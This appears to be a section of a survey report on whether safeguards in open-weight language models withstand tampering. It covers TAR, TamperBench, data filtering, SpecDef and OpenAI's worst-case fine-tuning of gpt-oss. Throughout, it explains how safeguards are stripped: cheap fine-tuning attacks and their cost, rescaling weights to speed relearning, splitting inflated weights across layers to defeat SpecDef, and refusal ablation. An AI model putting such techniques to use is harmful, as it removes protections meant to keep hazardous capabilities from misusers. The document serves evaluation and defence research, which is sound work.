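Qi and colleagues drew up a checklist for anyone who wants to claim that a safeguard is durable:

- Run each attack with several random seeds and report the worst result for the defence.
- Attack the model with software that many people have already used and debugged.
- Say exactly which attacks the defence covers. Test that whole range thoroughly, or make a smaller claim.
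- Check a wide range of ordinary abilities, and check that other safeguards still work.
- Do not call something unlearning until you have tried different question formats and fine-tuning on unrelated data.

They also want testers to study how a defence works and design attacks against it, because standard attacks may miss its particular weakness. Researchers defending image classifiers against doctored pictures learned this over several years. Leading conferences accepted many of their defences, which other researchers then broke with small changes to the attack.

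The final version of the TAR paper meets some of these demands. Tamirisa and colleagues ran each attack three times, but they reported the average result instead of the worst, which the checklist calls for. Their headline figure is also an average over different attacks, and Qi and colleagues objected to how the August version calculated it. Of the 28 attacks in that version, 20 used the same training text with different settings, while the most effective method accounted for only two. Adding more near-copies of a weak attack would have improved TAR's average without making the model any safer.

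Dahlgren and Muhamed (2026), in *TamperTest*, suggest measuring a model throughout an attack as well as before and after it. A safeguard that lasts for 400 steps is better than one that fails after 50, even if both models end up in the same state. They tested eleven models every 100 steps during attacks of 500 steps, and at each point multiplied two numbers:

score(t) = safety(t) × capability(t)

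Here t is the number of steps so far, safety is the share of WMDP biosecurity questions the model gets wrong, and capability is its average accuracy on three general tests. The final score is the area under this curve. The TAR model came last, with 0.145, while an undefended Llama 3.1 model of the same size scored 0.316. TAR scored 0.917 on safety but only 0.144 on capability.

The safety figure is suspiciously high. A model that guessed would get 75% of the questions wrong, so one that gets about 92% wrong is probably often failing to give a valid answer. The ranking also depends on weighting usefulness and safety equally, which a developer worried about biological weapons might not do. Some defences, such as SEAM, are designed to make an attacked model collapse, so this score counts their intended result as a failure. Dahlgren and Muhamed allow for different weights on the two numbers,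 but a fair comparison also needs to separate the damage a defence does to honest users from the damage it does to attackers.

### TamperBench

The most systematic test so far is *TamperBench*, released in February 2026. It tested 21 open-weight models from the Llama, Qwen and Mistral families, including five versions of Llama-3-8B-Instruct to which other teams had added defences. Each model was tampered with in nine ways. Two used harmless training data, to imitate a user who does not intend to remove the safeguards. Six used harmful data, and one altered the model's internal activity without changing its weights.

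For each combination of model and attack, *TamperBench* tried 40 sets of attack settings and kept the set that made the model most harmful. It scored answers to harmful requests from 0 to 1, according to whether the model complied and how specific and convincing its answer was. To limit lost ability, it counted an attack only if the model's score on MMLU-Pro, a harder version of MMLU, fell by no more than 10% of its previous value.

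Without such a limit, a test can count a model as dangerous even when the attack has ruined it. When the researchers removed the limit, one attack cut Qwen3-8B's MMLU-Pro score from 59% to 18%. The resulting model agreed to harmful requests, but it might not have been much use to anyone who made them.

Even with the limit, the researchers found an effective attack on each of the 21 models, and the worst result for each was above 0.74. In early tests of one harmful attack on two larger models, greater size gave no protection either. A Llama model with 70 billion weights reached 0.93, compared with 0.83 for the version with eight billion.

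TAR helped somewhat, lowering the worst harmfulness score of Llama-3-8B-Instruct by 0.12, more than most of the other defences did. But before any attack, the TAR model scored only about 18% on MMLU-Pro, compared with about 45% for the undefended model. Eight points of that loss came from failing to answer in the requested format, and the rest from wrong answers. The 10% limit applied to each model's own starting score, so an attacker who succeeded against TAR still ended up with a poor model. That might count in TAR's favour if every strong model had the same protection, but at present an attacker can download the ordinary version of Llama instead.

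The researchers themselves then applied seven defences, including TAR, to three models. Most made little difference against the full set of attacks. On Llama-3-8B-Instruct, TAR reduced average harmfulness after malicious attacks from 0.85 to 0.79, but had no effect on the other two models. Two of the other defences cut the Llama models' MMLU-Pro scores to between 7% and 9%, but the attacked models still averaged at least 0.70 for harmfulness.

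Some defences did better when the researchers weakened the attack to at most 64 steps, with only 2% of the training data harmful. The defence Booster tries to reduce the effect of harmful examples during fine-tuning. After the researchers tuned it against this weak attack, Qwen3-8B's harmfulness score fell from 0.56 to 0.07. Similarly tuning a version of TAR lowered Llama-3-8B-Instruct's score from 0.39 to 0.22. Against a full-strength attack, every model with these defences scored 0.82 or higher.

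*TamperBench* confirmed a pattern that Casper and colleagues had noticed across the field. Teams report that their safeguards resist thousands or even tens of thousands of steps, but outside testers find that the best ones last for several hundred. The paper does not settle how well every kind of safeguard works, because its researchers measured refusals, where TAR had been weak from the beginning, and did not test methods that try to keep harmful knowledge out of a model. Most of the models they tested were also small by current standards.

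### What counts as broken?

Whether a safeguard has failed depends partly on whom it was supposed to stop. Qi and colleagues distinguish between an average user, who might remove safeguards by accident, and a determined attacker. A defence against accidents can be useful even if it sometimes fails, but a defence that stops most attackers may not be enough if a single attacker could use the model to cause a catastrophe.

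TAR and RepNoise were both designed to stop deliberate attacks, and such attacks broke both. The weakened attack in *TamperBench* is closer to the average user's situation. A company that fine-tunes a model on thousands of customer emails may include a few nasty ones, and Booster's results suggest that a developer could give that company some protection. CRL, another defence in *TamperBench*, reduced average harmfulness from 0.35 to 0.26 after fine-tuning on harmless data but did almost nothing against malicious attacks.

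Qi and colleagues think that developers of AI safeguards should state which attacks and resources a safeguard can withstand. They compare this to the TL-15 rating for safes, which certifies that a safe can withstand an expert with a limited set of common burglary tools for 15 minutes. A buyer knows what the rating covers and can decide whether it is enough.

Tamirisa and colleagues said the August 2024 version of TAR withstood fine-tuning attacks of up to 5,000 steps, which served as something like a rating. Qi and colleagues broke it with attacks of 1,000 steps. Their results do not directly test the later claim of about 500 steps, but several attacks in Tamirisa and colleagues' own final tests succeeded. A careful rating would have to exclude those kinds of attack, which would show attackers which ones to use. It would also have to cover more than fine-tuning, because *Open-Weight LLM Fine-Tuning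 Defenses are Susceptible to Simple Attacks* (Kuo, Smith and Yadav, 2026) and *Beyond Harmful Fine-Tuning* both describe attacks that defeated safeguards of this kind without fine-tuning.

The comparison with safes also makes model safeguards look better than they are. Fifteen minutes of resistance is valuable in a safe because an alarm may go off or a guard may come round. Delay alone is worth much less in a downloaded model, because nobody will interrupt the attacker. They can take months, start again from a fresh copy after every mistake, and share the result with anyone once it works.

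### Is it still worth raising the cost?

Tamirisa and colleagues, like other defenders of this research, reply that a safeguard doesn't have to be unbreakable to be useful. Qi and colleagues partly agree, saying that the defences they broke might still make some attacks harder and that later versions might do better. They also think durable safeguards could give closed models extra protection if somebody steals the weights.

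The reply is right in principle, because some people who would misuse a model would give up if removing a safeguard took several weeks of expert work. But the published results fall well short of that. Five attempts to break TAR cost perhaps a few dollars in computing, or a few tens of dollars on a pessimistic estimate. Neither Qi and colleagues nor the *TamperBench* researchers found a defence that was clearly expensive to break, though neither team set out to measure the cost of an attack in money and labour. Future tests could report that cost, which would be more useful to a developer or regulator than the number of training steps.

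Even a safeguard that is hard to remove would protect less than it seems to if one person could remove it for everybody else. Casper and colleagues report that people have already fine-tuned thousands of open-weight text models specifically to disable their safeguards. Once someone uploads such a model, others need only download it. This may be less of a problem for knowledge about biological weapons, because fewer people would want to publish it and hosting sites would have strong reasons to take it down. For ordinary refusals on a popular model, protection depends on how hard the safeguards are to remove for the first person willing to do so and share the result.

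## Does keeping dangerous material out of training hold up better?

Refusal training, unlearning and defences such as TAR start with a model that already has dangerous knowledge. They make that knowledge harder to reach, but attackers have usually needed little data to recover it. Pretraining data filtering removes the dangerous material before training begins, so the model never learns it and attackers would have to teach it themselves.

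Teaching a model hazardous facts should take more data than restoring its knowledge of facts it already learned. Qi and colleagues restored the TAR model's knowledge of hazardous biology with text that left the subject out, but the same text shouldn't teach those facts to a model that never learned them. An attacker would need documents that contain the facts, and probably a lot of documents.

O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025), in *Deep Ignorance*, tested this reasoning by training models from scratch with and without a filter. The researchers came from the non-profit lab EleutherAI, the UK AI Security Institute (a government body that tests AI models) and the University of Oxford. In a blog post also titled *Deep Ignorance*, EleutherAI explains that it took on the project because people keep finding ways past safeguards that suppress knowledge, and because suppression is plausible only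 when users must go through the developer's servers.

### How the filter worked

O'Brien and colleagues wanted a model without knowledge of the biology covered by WMDP. WMDP's makers had collected 24,453 scientific papers on hazardous subjects. O'Brien's team used a language model to extract technical terms from about 15,000 of these papers, and after a second check they had a list of 6,178 terms. A simple program then searched every training document for these terms. Documents with fewer than two of them, about 92% of the web pages, passed without further review.

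A classifier, a small model that sorts text into categories, could then examine the rest. The researchers trained it on about 198,000 labelled documents and set a very cautious threshold, so it rejected a document if it gave any part more than about a 1% probability of being hazardous.

The "strong" filter skipped the classifier and removed everything the word list flagged, which was 8.42% of the web pages and 9.36% of the documents in a final stage of training on higher-quality text. The "weak" filter used the classifier only in the final stage, where it reduced the share of documents removed to 4.96%. All the models had 6.9 billion weights and trained on 550 billion tokens, so the filter was the main difference between them.

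Even for the version of the filter that used the most compute, building the tools and running both stages over all the data took 2.62 × 10²⁰ arithmetic operations, only 0.83% of the 3.14 × 10²² used to train one model.

| Test | No filter | Strong filter | Weak filter |
|---|---|---|---|
| WMDP biology, multiple choice | 43.0% | 35.4% | 34.0% |
| WMDP biology, each answer scored separately | 36.3% | 24.4% | 26.8% |
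| Average of four general tests | 56.1% | 55.5% | 57.9% |

Guessing scores 25% on both biology tests. The multiple-choice version leaves out 405 questions that three other models all answered correctly from the answer choices alone. On the full test, which includes those questions, always picking the longest answer scores 46%. The second version removes more of the clues in the answer choices by never showing them to the model side by side. On that version, the strong filter brought the score down to chance.

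O'Brien and colleagues found no overall loss on general tests of common sense, reading and a wide range of school and university subjects. But the filter was crude. When the researchers checked its word list on a mixture that included web pages, it caught 98% of the hazardous documents, but more than half of what it flagged was harmless. The list included "bioinformatics" and "inactivated vaccine", so a medical company might notice gaps that these tests miss. The researchers accept that removing so much data could have unpredictable effects, though they expect better filters to reduce the problem.

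Anthropic has tried something similar on its own models. In *Enhancing Model Safety through Pretraining Data Filtering*, Chen, Tucker and colleagues (2025) used a classifier to remove text about chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons from the pretraining data. This cut the part of the model's score above random guessing by a third, and the model kept its useful abilities. By the same measure, the strong filter in *Deep Ignorance* cut the multiple-choice score by 42%, although the two teams used different tests.

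### What happened under fine-tuning

O'Brien and colleagues then attacked their own models by fine-tuning them on the papers that WMDP's makers had collected. They went through the collection twice, for a total of 305 million tokens and up to 10,000 steps. Two of the four runs changed all the model's weights, and two used parameter-efficient fine-tuning, which takes less compute and had defeated TAR.

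The filtered models resisted fine-tuning for up to 10,000 steps. The researchers report that filtering lasted more than ten times as long as circuit breaking, a method applied after training that scrambles a model's representations of harmful text. Fine-tuning on harmless Wikipedia articles quickly undid circuit breaking but left the filtered models' biology scores unchanged. We would expect this if the filtered models lack the dangerous knowledge, and TAR had failed the same test.

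Stephen Casper, one of the two lead researchers, said in the announcement by the University of Oxford (2025) that the filtered model "had no basis for acquiring dangerous capabilities, even after further training attempts". O'Brien and colleagues are more cautious in the paper itself. They write that 10,000 steps is not very much fine-tuning in absolute terms, and that anyone able to run 100 steps could almost certainly run more.

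### What a filtered model can still do

A filtered model can still use dangerous information that somebody gives it. To test this, the researchers had Anthropic's Claude write 1,000 questions from the abstracts of hazardous biology papers. The filtered models answered well when the relevant abstract was in the prompt. Adding circuit breaking stopped this, because it interferes with how the model handles such text wherever the text comes from. The two methods therefore cover different weaknesses. But when the researchers fine-tuned the models and also gave them the abstracts, none of the defences held, alone or together.

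O'Brien and colleagues point out that a person with a search engine could find the same papers, so a model that only repeats them gives limited extra help. This point is more reassuring for a small model than for a strong one, which could read hundreds of papers and combine what they say.

Filtering also seems to have little effect on how a model behaves, as opposed to what it knows. O'Brien and colleagues tested two of another team's models, each with 1.7 billion weights, one of them trained on data without toxic and harmful text. The filtered model was only slightly harder to fine-tune into answering harmful requests, and it was easier to mislead with a prompt full of examples of bad answers. They suspect that filtering works for precise facts that appear in a small share of documents, but not for tendencies such as rudeness or willingness to help with a crime.

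They also tried adding false biology to the filtered training data, but it didn't work. The false documents often raised the filtered models' scores, perhaps because they taught the models enough about the style of the subject to guess better.

### Ten thousand steps or fifty dollars

In *The Effectiveness and Durability of Pretraining Data Filtering in Protein Language Models*, published in October 2026, Maiwald, McNeill and colleagues estimated that one run of the *Deep Ignorance* attack that changes every weight would cost about $50. O'Brien and colleagues had reported about 17 hours on two H200 graphics processors. Maiwald and colleagues take this to cover all four runs, which makes 34 processor-hours, or 8.5 per run. They allow about 10 for a run that changes every weight, since it takes longer than a parameter-efficient one, and use a price of $5 per processor-hour.

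The size of the model and the amount of data lead to the same figure. Each step used 16 passages of up to 2,048 tokens, so 10,000 steps could cover at most 328 million tokens, and the actual total was 305 million. Training takes roughly six operations per weight per token:

6 × (6.86 × 10⁹ weights) × (3.05 × 10⁸ tokens) ≈ 1.26 × 10¹⁹ operations

An H100, a slightly older processor with about the same peak speed, can do 9.89 × 10¹⁴ operations a second. Maiwald and colleagues assume elsewhere that fine-tuning reaches 34% of that peak. At that rate the attack takes about 10.4 hours and costs $52.

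So the 10,000 steps and the $50 describe the same experiment. O'Brien and colleagues say their models resisted up to 10,000 steps, while Maiwald and colleagues say recovering the lost performance takes up to 10,000 steps. If recovery was incomplete by then, another 10,000 steps would cost another $50. Training the model took about 15,600 processor-hours, or about $78,000 at the same price, so a 10,000-step attack costs less than a thousandth as much.

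Comparing step counts also overstates the improvement over earlier safeguards, because steps differ in size. Qi and colleagues used up to 1,000 steps of 64 examples against TAR. *Deep Ignorance* used ten times as many steps but only two and a half times as many examples. Its attack required between 5 and 29 times as many arithmetic operations as the ones that broke TAR. That is a real gain, but it only raises the computing cost of an attack from a trivial sum to the price of a restaurant meal.

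Attacking a larger model would cost more. For a model with 690 billion weights, the cost would be about $5,000 if the same 305 million tokens were enough, which nobody has tested.

### The price of the data

Maiwald and colleagues acknowledge that the $50 applies only to an attacker who already has suitable data. Getting that data could cost far more than the computing. O'Brien and colleagues cite a cost of over $200,000 for making the WMDP datasets and tests, and think an attacker might have to spend tens of thousands of dollars and find expert help. Truly dangerous material might be harder to collect than these fairly harmless substitutes. O'Brien and colleagues also chose not to publish the documents their filter removed.

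Still, WMDP's papers came from PubMed, a public index of medical research. Much of the expense came from having experts choose them and write questions, and that work only has to be done once if somebody shares the collection or the fine-tuned model. Filtering should therefore give more protection when few people have the missing material than when anyone can download it in bulk.

The form of the fine-tuning data also matters. In *Limits of Convergence-Rate Control for Open-Weight Safety*, Rosati, Zeng and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned the strongly filtered model on WMDP questions instead of scientific papers, holding back 255 questions for the test. At the highest learning rate, the model's accuracy on the unseen questions rose from 41% to over 60% in about 126 steps of six questions each. That took more steps than with any of the safeguards added after training that they tried at the same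 rate, but far fewer than 10,000.

Some of this rise probably came from learning the test's tricks. A model that got all 405 guessable questions right and answered the other 868 at random would score about 49% without knowing any biology. Such tricks could fully explain the 48% that the filtered model reached after 510 steps at a lower learning rate, but not all of a score above 60%. O'Brien and colleagues had warned that their attacks could give only a lower bound on what the models might relearn, and a few hundred well-chosen questions may teach a model faster than thousands of papers.

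### Removing viruses from protein models

Maiwald and colleagues, several of whom work at the UK AI Security Institute, studied whether the effects of filtering last longer in specialised biological models. A protein language model trains on sequences of amino acids, the building blocks of proteins, much as a chatbot trains on words. It learns to fill in hidden parts of a sequence, and biologists use it to predict how a mutation will change a protein. Developers usually release these models with open weights, and some already leave viruses out of the training data.

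The researchers trained a model called ESM-2 at five sizes, from 8 million to 3 billion weights. The broadest of their four filters removed all viral proteins and their close relatives, and the narrowest removed only proteins from viruses that infect humans. They compared each filtered model with an unfiltered one of the same size.

Filtering out viral proteins mainly weakened predictions about those proteins, and this selectivity was greater in larger models. From the smallest model size to the largest, the unfiltered model's predictions of mutation effects in viral proteins improved by 0.196, on a scale where 1 is perfect agreement with laboratory rankings. The filtered model's improved by only 0.071. On non-viral proteins, the two improved almost equally, by 0.232 and 0.231. A developer could therefore filter out viral proteins with almost no loss of performance on other proteins.

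Most of the loss, though, came from retroviruses, the family that includes HIV. On nine sets of experiments with the family that includes influenza, the largest filtered model did almost as well as the unfiltered one. The researchers therefore claim only that filtering is moderately effective.

It was not durable. Fine-tuning on the missing viral sequences restored the lost performance at every size.

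| Weights in the model | Operations needed to restore viral sequence prediction | Approximate cost |
|---|---|---|
| 150 million | 0.29–0.44 × 10¹⁸ | $1–$1.50 |
| 650 million | 4.1–4.6 × 10¹⁸ | $14–$15 |
| 3 billion | 14–24 × 10¹⁸ | $47–$79 |

The costs assume $4 an hour for an H100. They are ranges because the researchers tested the models only at intervals during fine-tuning. Larger models learned more from each step, but they had more to recover, so they needed more data overall. Maiwald and colleagues think the cost could become a serious obstacle for much larger models. The cost rose at least ninefold between 150 million and 650 million weights, but no more than sixfold between 650 million and 3 billion, a similar increase in size. Two increases, measured with one training run per model, are too little evidence to predict the cost at hundreds of billions of weights.

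Someone attacking a protein model can also get the data they need, since most of the relevant sequences are public. Maiwald and colleagues conclude that developers may need to control access to the models or the data as well.

### Skills that grow out of harmless material

An attacker must teach a filtered model the missing knowledge only if the developer has removed everything that could lead to it. Maiwald and colleagues fine-tuned their largest filtered model on harmless data, consisting only of laboratory results for non-viral proteins. This closed 63% of the gap between its performance and the original unfiltered model's in predictions for viral proteins. The same fine-tuning also improved the unfiltered model, so the filtered model still performed worse when both were fine-tuned.

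The developers of Evo 2, an open-weight model trained on DNA, left out the genomes of viruses that infect plants, animals and other complex organisms. *The Limits of Data Filtering in Bio-Foundation Models*, by Wei, Siegel and Henderson, describes filtering as the method developers rely on to keep harmful knowledge out of such models. But according to Scale AI, which took part in the research on Evo 2, harmful knowledge may persist in the model's hidden layers, where common techniques can recover it.

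Filtering probably runs into the same difficulty with cyberattack skills. To limit misuse, Moonshot removed cyberattack material from the training data of Kimi K3.1 Pro, which was released in October 2026, but this kind of filter may leave in much of what a hacker needs.

Filtering is probably less suited to cybersecurity than to rare facts about pathogens, because hacking draws heavily on ordinary programming. A model that can find and fix faults in software has most of what it needs to exploit them, and a developer selling a coding model will not remove programming from its training. Moonshot's decision still matters because it shows that a leading open-weight developer is willing to filter its training data for safety.

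### Putting dangerous knowledge where developers can remove it

Another approach keeps the dangerous material in the training data but lets it change only a small, chosen set of weights, which the developer deletes before release. Maiwald and colleagues, who review this work, see an advantage over filtering because a single training run produces two models. The developer could publish the version without the dangerous knowledge and offer the full version to approved users, such as vaccine researchers, through its own servers.

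This would also make filtering less costly for a developer that wants to sell the complete model. The main weakness would remain, because an attacker with the right data could still try to teach the published version what the developer deleted.

### What would a guarantee have to cover?

All of these results come from trying particular attacks, and a new attack can overturn them. Some researchers have looked for a mathematical guarantee instead. Rosati, Carbo and colleagues (2026), in *Removing Information Content Does Not Certify Tamper Resistance in Open-Weight Models*, define such a guarantee, or certificate, as a minimum number of training steps, B, that an attacker must take:

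B ≤ the smallest T(A) for any attack A in the family

Here T(A) is the number of steps that attack A needs to reach its goal. B has to be correct for the fastest attack in the family, or for the only attack if the family contains just one, with fixed data, software and settings.

In Rosati's February tests of TAR, resistance to fine-tuning depended heavily on the learning rate. At the lowest rate, 510 steps barely moved the model's biology score, which ended at 31%. At the highest, the score passed 60% in about 66 steps. A certificate of resistance to more than 500 steps at the lowest rate could therefore be accurate but worthless against someone who changed that one setting.

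### Slowing the attacker's training

The February paper also introduced SpecDef, a method that can provably slow fine-tuning when nobody is trying to get around it. Suppose part of a model multiplies its input by a and then by b, and both are 1. If the developer changes a to 0.001 and b to 1,000, the output stays the same. But training adjusts the two numbers separately, and changing a by 0.001 now alters the output a thousand times as much as before. Training steps of the usual size overshoot, so anyone fine-tuning the model has to take tiny ones.

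SpecDef does this to selected layers of a real model. The theory relies on a quantity L, which measures how sharply the error curves as the weights change. For the most efficient training method of the usual kind, in favourable conditions, the number of steps needed is about:

√(2L · d² / ε) − 1

Here d is the distance between the released weights and the ones the attacker wants, and ε is the error the attacker will accept. Making L a million times larger multiplies the number of steps by about a thousand. If L is made large enough, each step becomes too small for the computer's number format to represent.

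In tests on a Llama model with eight billion weights, SpecDef multiplied selected values by 10,000, and fine-tuning then wrecked the model within about 13 steps on average at all five learning rates. Before any attack, the model's scores on general tests changed by no more than a point. But SpecDef also blocks harmless fine-tuning, which would remove one of the main reasons people want open weights.

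It also fails against an attacker who knows the method. Rosati and colleagues prove that such an attacker can add layers and spread each inflated number across them. One factor of a million becomes three factors of 100, and training works again, though the model is larger. On a small model, undoing a multiplier of 100,000 took about four times as many weights, and undoing one of 10 million took about ten times as many. A hundredfold increase in the multiplier therefore required a model only about two and a half times larger.

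The proof covers any method that works only by slowing training in this way, under standard assumptions about how networks behave. Rosati and colleagues therefore separate safety, by which they mean preventing accidents, from security against people who want to remove the protection. They think SpecDef could help prevent accidents and deter attackers with little skill or money, but could not stop a government.

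### Why missing information is not enough

The October paper shows why filtering is not guaranteed to avoid this problem, even though it removes the knowledge instead of slowing its return.

Suppose a model has two weights, a and b, and outputs a × b × x, where x is either 1 or −1 and the correct answer is always x. With a = 0 and b = 1, the output is always 0, so it contains no information about the answer. Yet one training step with a learning rate of 1 changes a to 1, and the model is then right every time. With a = 0 and b = 0, the output is also always 0, but changing either weight alone has no effect, so the gradient is zero and ordinary training never changes the weights.

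Both models have lost the same information, but one recovers it in a single step and the other never does. A developer therefore cannot tell which kind of model it has by measuring how much information is missing. Even the second model is safe only against ordinary training, because an attacker could first move b slightly away from zero and then train it.

Similarly, a language model trained without papers on hazardous biology misses what those papers would have taught it, but it still learns general biology, chemistry and how to read a scientific argument. This knowledge may let it learn the missing subject quickly, and filtering itself doesn't limit how quickly.

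Rosati and colleagues tested this on the *Deep Ignorance* models, again by training on WMDP questions. They rescaled some of the weights without changing any output, much as in the example above with 0.001 and 1,000. The rescaling took a single pass over those weights and no extra data.

| Model | Steps to reach 60% on the training questions | Final score on unseen questions |
|---|---|---|
| Unfiltered | 125 | 60.0% |
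| Filtered | 150 | 45.3% |
| Filtered, rescaled to learn faster | 125 | 54.0% |
| Unfiltered, rescaled to learn slower | 225 | 42.7% |

After rescaling, the filtered model learned the training questions as fast as the unfiltered one. Rescaling in the other direction made the unfiltered model, which had seen all the hazardous papers, look more resistant than the filtered one. Rosati and colleagues suggest that filtering may add little or no resistance once an attacker can choose the scale of the weights.

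The evidence for that suggestion is weaker than the evidence for the theorem. Rosati and colleagues ran each version three times, and the rescaled filtered model still finished six points behind the unfiltered one on unseen questions, a gap about as large as the variation between runs. Their attack on test questions lasted only 293 steps, so it remains unknown whether rescaling would also shorten the 10,000-step attack on scientific papers. They say that filtering can still be useful, and that their proof rules out only a guarantee based on missing information alone.

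A guarantee would also have to limit what the attacker's training can do, which is hard when the attacker has all the weights and chooses the software. In the February paper, Rosati and colleagues suggest exploring encryption that lets people run a model without reading its weights, and hardware that checks what software is running. Both would give developers more control by making the weights less open.

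## What else can a developer do before and after releasing weights?

Before release, a developer decides which abilities to train and whether to publish the weights at all. If it publishes, it also chooses which version to release, when, and on what terms. None of these choices depends on a durable safeguard, but to make them well, the developer needs to know how dangerous the model could become once others can use and modify it.

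### OpenAI's attack on its own model

Developers commonly test the model they plan to release and report how often it refuses harmful requests, but they learn little from this about what someone could do after removing the refusals. Before OpenAI published gpt-oss in August 2025, its researchers ran a worst-case fine-tuning test, in which a developer tries to make its own model as dangerous as possible through fine-tuning. *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs* (Wallace, Watkins and colleagues, 2025) describes the test on gpt-oss-120b, the larger of the two models.

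OpenAI voluntarily considered an attacker with skilled engineers, specialist data and a computing budget of at least a million dollars, but without the means to train a comparable model from scratch. This attacker was closer to the ten-million-dollar one that Brooks had objected to in SB 1047 than to those who defeated TAR with attacks costing a few dollars each.

The researchers used reinforcement learning, in which a model attempts tasks and training strengthens the behavior that scores well. They first rewarded gpt-oss for complying with unsafe requests. Refusals fell to nearly zero, and the model kept its general abilities.

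For biology, they continued this training, giving the model a web browser and specialist questions, including those in WMDP. In early experiments, the model was furthest behind human experts at finding mistakes in laboratory procedures. The researchers therefore had o3, one of OpenAI's hosted models, insert errors into real procedures, and trained gpt-oss to spot them. For cybersecurity, they gave the model hacking tools and 264 "capture the flag" challenges, competition puzzles in which the solver breaks into a system to find hidden text.

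The biology training worked quite well. On long written questions about the stages of making a biological threat, the released model scored zero because it refused to answer, while the fine-tuned model scored higher than the experts. The fine-tuned model still did worse than experts at correcting laboratory procedures. Much of the improvement came from removing refusals and adding the browser.

The cybersecurity training raised scores on professional-level challenges by less than the margin of error, and no version of the model could break into any of five simulated networks without hints. Removing refusals didn't help because gpt-oss had never refused these tasks. It mostly failed through ordinary mistakes, such as mismanaging its time, misusing its tools or stopping too soon. Wallace and colleagues estimated that it would need 367 attempts at each professional challenge to solve 75% of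 them. An attacker searching open-source code for flaws could make that many attempts, but one trying to stay unnoticed on a live network probably couldn't.

### How the results supported release

OpenAI compared the fine-tuned gpt-oss with o3, which it had already judged below its "High" level of danger. In biology, a model reaches that level if it could give a novice meaningful help in creating a known biological threat. The fine-tuned model beat o3 by one point on one of OpenAI's biology tests and did worse on the others. It never beat o3 on cybersecurity. SecureBio, a non-profit that studies biological risks, helped run four more tests, on which the two models scored about the same on average.

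OpenAI also compared gpt-oss with open-weight models from DeepSeek, Moonshot and Alibaba. After fine-tuning, gpt-oss was generally the most capable in biology, and it scored about three to five points higher than DeepSeek's R1 on SecureBio's tests when both could browse the web. But on most of OpenAI's tests, at least one of the other models already did about as well as the released version of gpt-oss without a browser. Wallace and colleagues concluded that publishing the weights might add a little to the biological capabilities available to everyone but would not advance them much. The findings contributed to OpenAI's decision to release the model.

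OpenAI did not fine-tune the rival models it compared with gpt-oss. Wallace and colleagues say they lacked the capacity to do so for every model, and that their results therefore underestimate the rivals' worst-case risk. This makes the fine-tuned gpt-oss look further ahead than it probably was, so the comparison errs on the side of caution. The comparison between unmodified models is less reassuring, because an attacker would modify gpt-oss. If it gains more from fine-tuning than its rivals do, similar starting scores would hide the difference.

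### Where this reasoning runs out

If gpt-oss had turned out to be much more dangerous than o3, OpenAI could have kept it on its own servers, published a weaker model, filtered the training data more strictly and retrained, or waited. All of these are expensive once a company has paid for training and planned a launch, but the test protects people only if the company is willing to choose one of them. Wallace and colleagues call the release decision "holistic", with test scores as one consideration among several, so outsiders can't tell what result would have stopped the release.

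A passing result also goes out of date as attack methods improve, and OpenAI cannot recall the weights. The researchers used OpenAI's best training methods of 2025, with fairly small datasets and simple tools, and they did not try training the model on the biology documents that OpenAI had filtered out. Better agent software might also fix some of the clumsiness that limited gpt-oss at hacking. However, an attacker with better methods would probably apply them to a newer and stronger open-weight model, which limits how much an old release adds to the danger.

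Those newer models are also a problem for the reasoning. If a developer may release anything only slightly more dangerous than what people can already download, the danger can rise with every release. Ten releases, each three points above the last on a test of hazardous skills, would raise the available level by 30 points without any one of them seeming reckless. Wallace and colleagues warn about this and say developers should consider the absolute level of risk as well as the increase.

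Open-weight models have improved quickly, especially in cybersecurity. In August 2025, neither gpt-oss nor o3 could break into OpenAI's simulated networks unaided. In September 2026, Anthropic found that GLM-5.3, an open-weight model from Z.ai (formerly Zhipu), wrote working exploits for known browser vulnerabilities in 12% of attempts, according to Stokel-Walker's *Hugging Face appears to be hosting a load of models* (2026). The tests differ, but a developer that asks only what its model adds to those already available is now comparing it with GLM-5.3. The UK AI Security Institute (UK AISI) found that the best open-weight model of June 2026 trailed closed models by four to seven months on cyber skills, down from six to ten months for models released in the first nine months of 2025.

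Comparing a model with existing ones is a good way to judge how much harm withholding it would prevent, which is little when an equally dangerous model is free to download. But the comparison cannot show that the level of danger developers have collectively reached is acceptable, and it lets the least careful developer set the standard for the rest.

### How many developers test this way?

In their survey, Casper and colleagues said they knew of only one frontier open-weight model, gpt-oss, whose developer had reported testing it with adversarial fine-tuning before release. They checked the technical reports of ten model families from 2025, the most downloaded from each of ten organisations as of mid-October. Six of the reports mentioned choosing training data with safety in mind, but none mentioned tamper-resistant training or staged release. They point out that a developer may take a precaution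 without reporting it.

*The Safety Gap Toolkit* (Dombrowski, Bowen and colleagues, 2025) had found much the same a few months earlier. Meta said it had assessed whether Llama could help with chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons, but did not publish its methods or results. Alibaba published a short test of Qwen2.5, apparently with its safeguards in place, and DeepSeek published no safety tests of R1.

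At least one developer, the American company Thinking Machines, has since followed OpenAI. It released its Inkling model on July 15, 2026 (*Inkling Model Card*, 2026). Thinking Machines' *A Safe Path to Open Weights* explains that the company fine-tuned Inkling and a smaller version to comply with harmful requests, then tested them on weapons-related and cyber tasks. Neither gave more help than existing open-weight models. Four outside organisations also tested Inkling before release.

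This was a weaker test than OpenAI's. Thinking Machines describes removing the refusals, whereas OpenAI also trained its model to be better at biology and hacking. The post gives the company's conclusions but not the scores, so readers cannot judge how close the comparison was. The company also justified the release relative to existing models, arguing that people could already download ones at least as strong in these areas.

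Governments also test open-weight models, sometimes too late to affect the decision to release them. *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2*, which the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) published on July 8, 2026, found that the model's cyber skills were similar to those of a closed model from February. Z.ai had released the weights 22 days before the assessment was published.

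### A cheaper way to measure the danger

Few developers have OpenAI's staff or computers, but a basic test needs much less. Dombrowski and colleagues, who work at the safety research organisation FAR.AI, published free software that removes a model's safeguards and measures the effect. It first estimates what they call effective dangerous capability:

effective dangerous capability = accuracy on WMDP × share of dangerous requests answered

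The safety gap is the increase in this score when the safeguards are removed. A model that gets 85% of the WMDP questions right and answers 5% of dangerous requests scores about 0.04 (0.85 × 0.05). If it answers 95% of them after tampering, its score rises to about 0.81, so the safety gap is 0.77.

The software can remove safeguards by fine-tuning the model on just 51 harmful requests with compliant answers, or by refusal ablation, which needs no training. Refusal ablation compares the model's internal activity on harmful and harmless prompts to find the pattern associated with refusing, then edits the weights so that the model can no longer produce that pattern.

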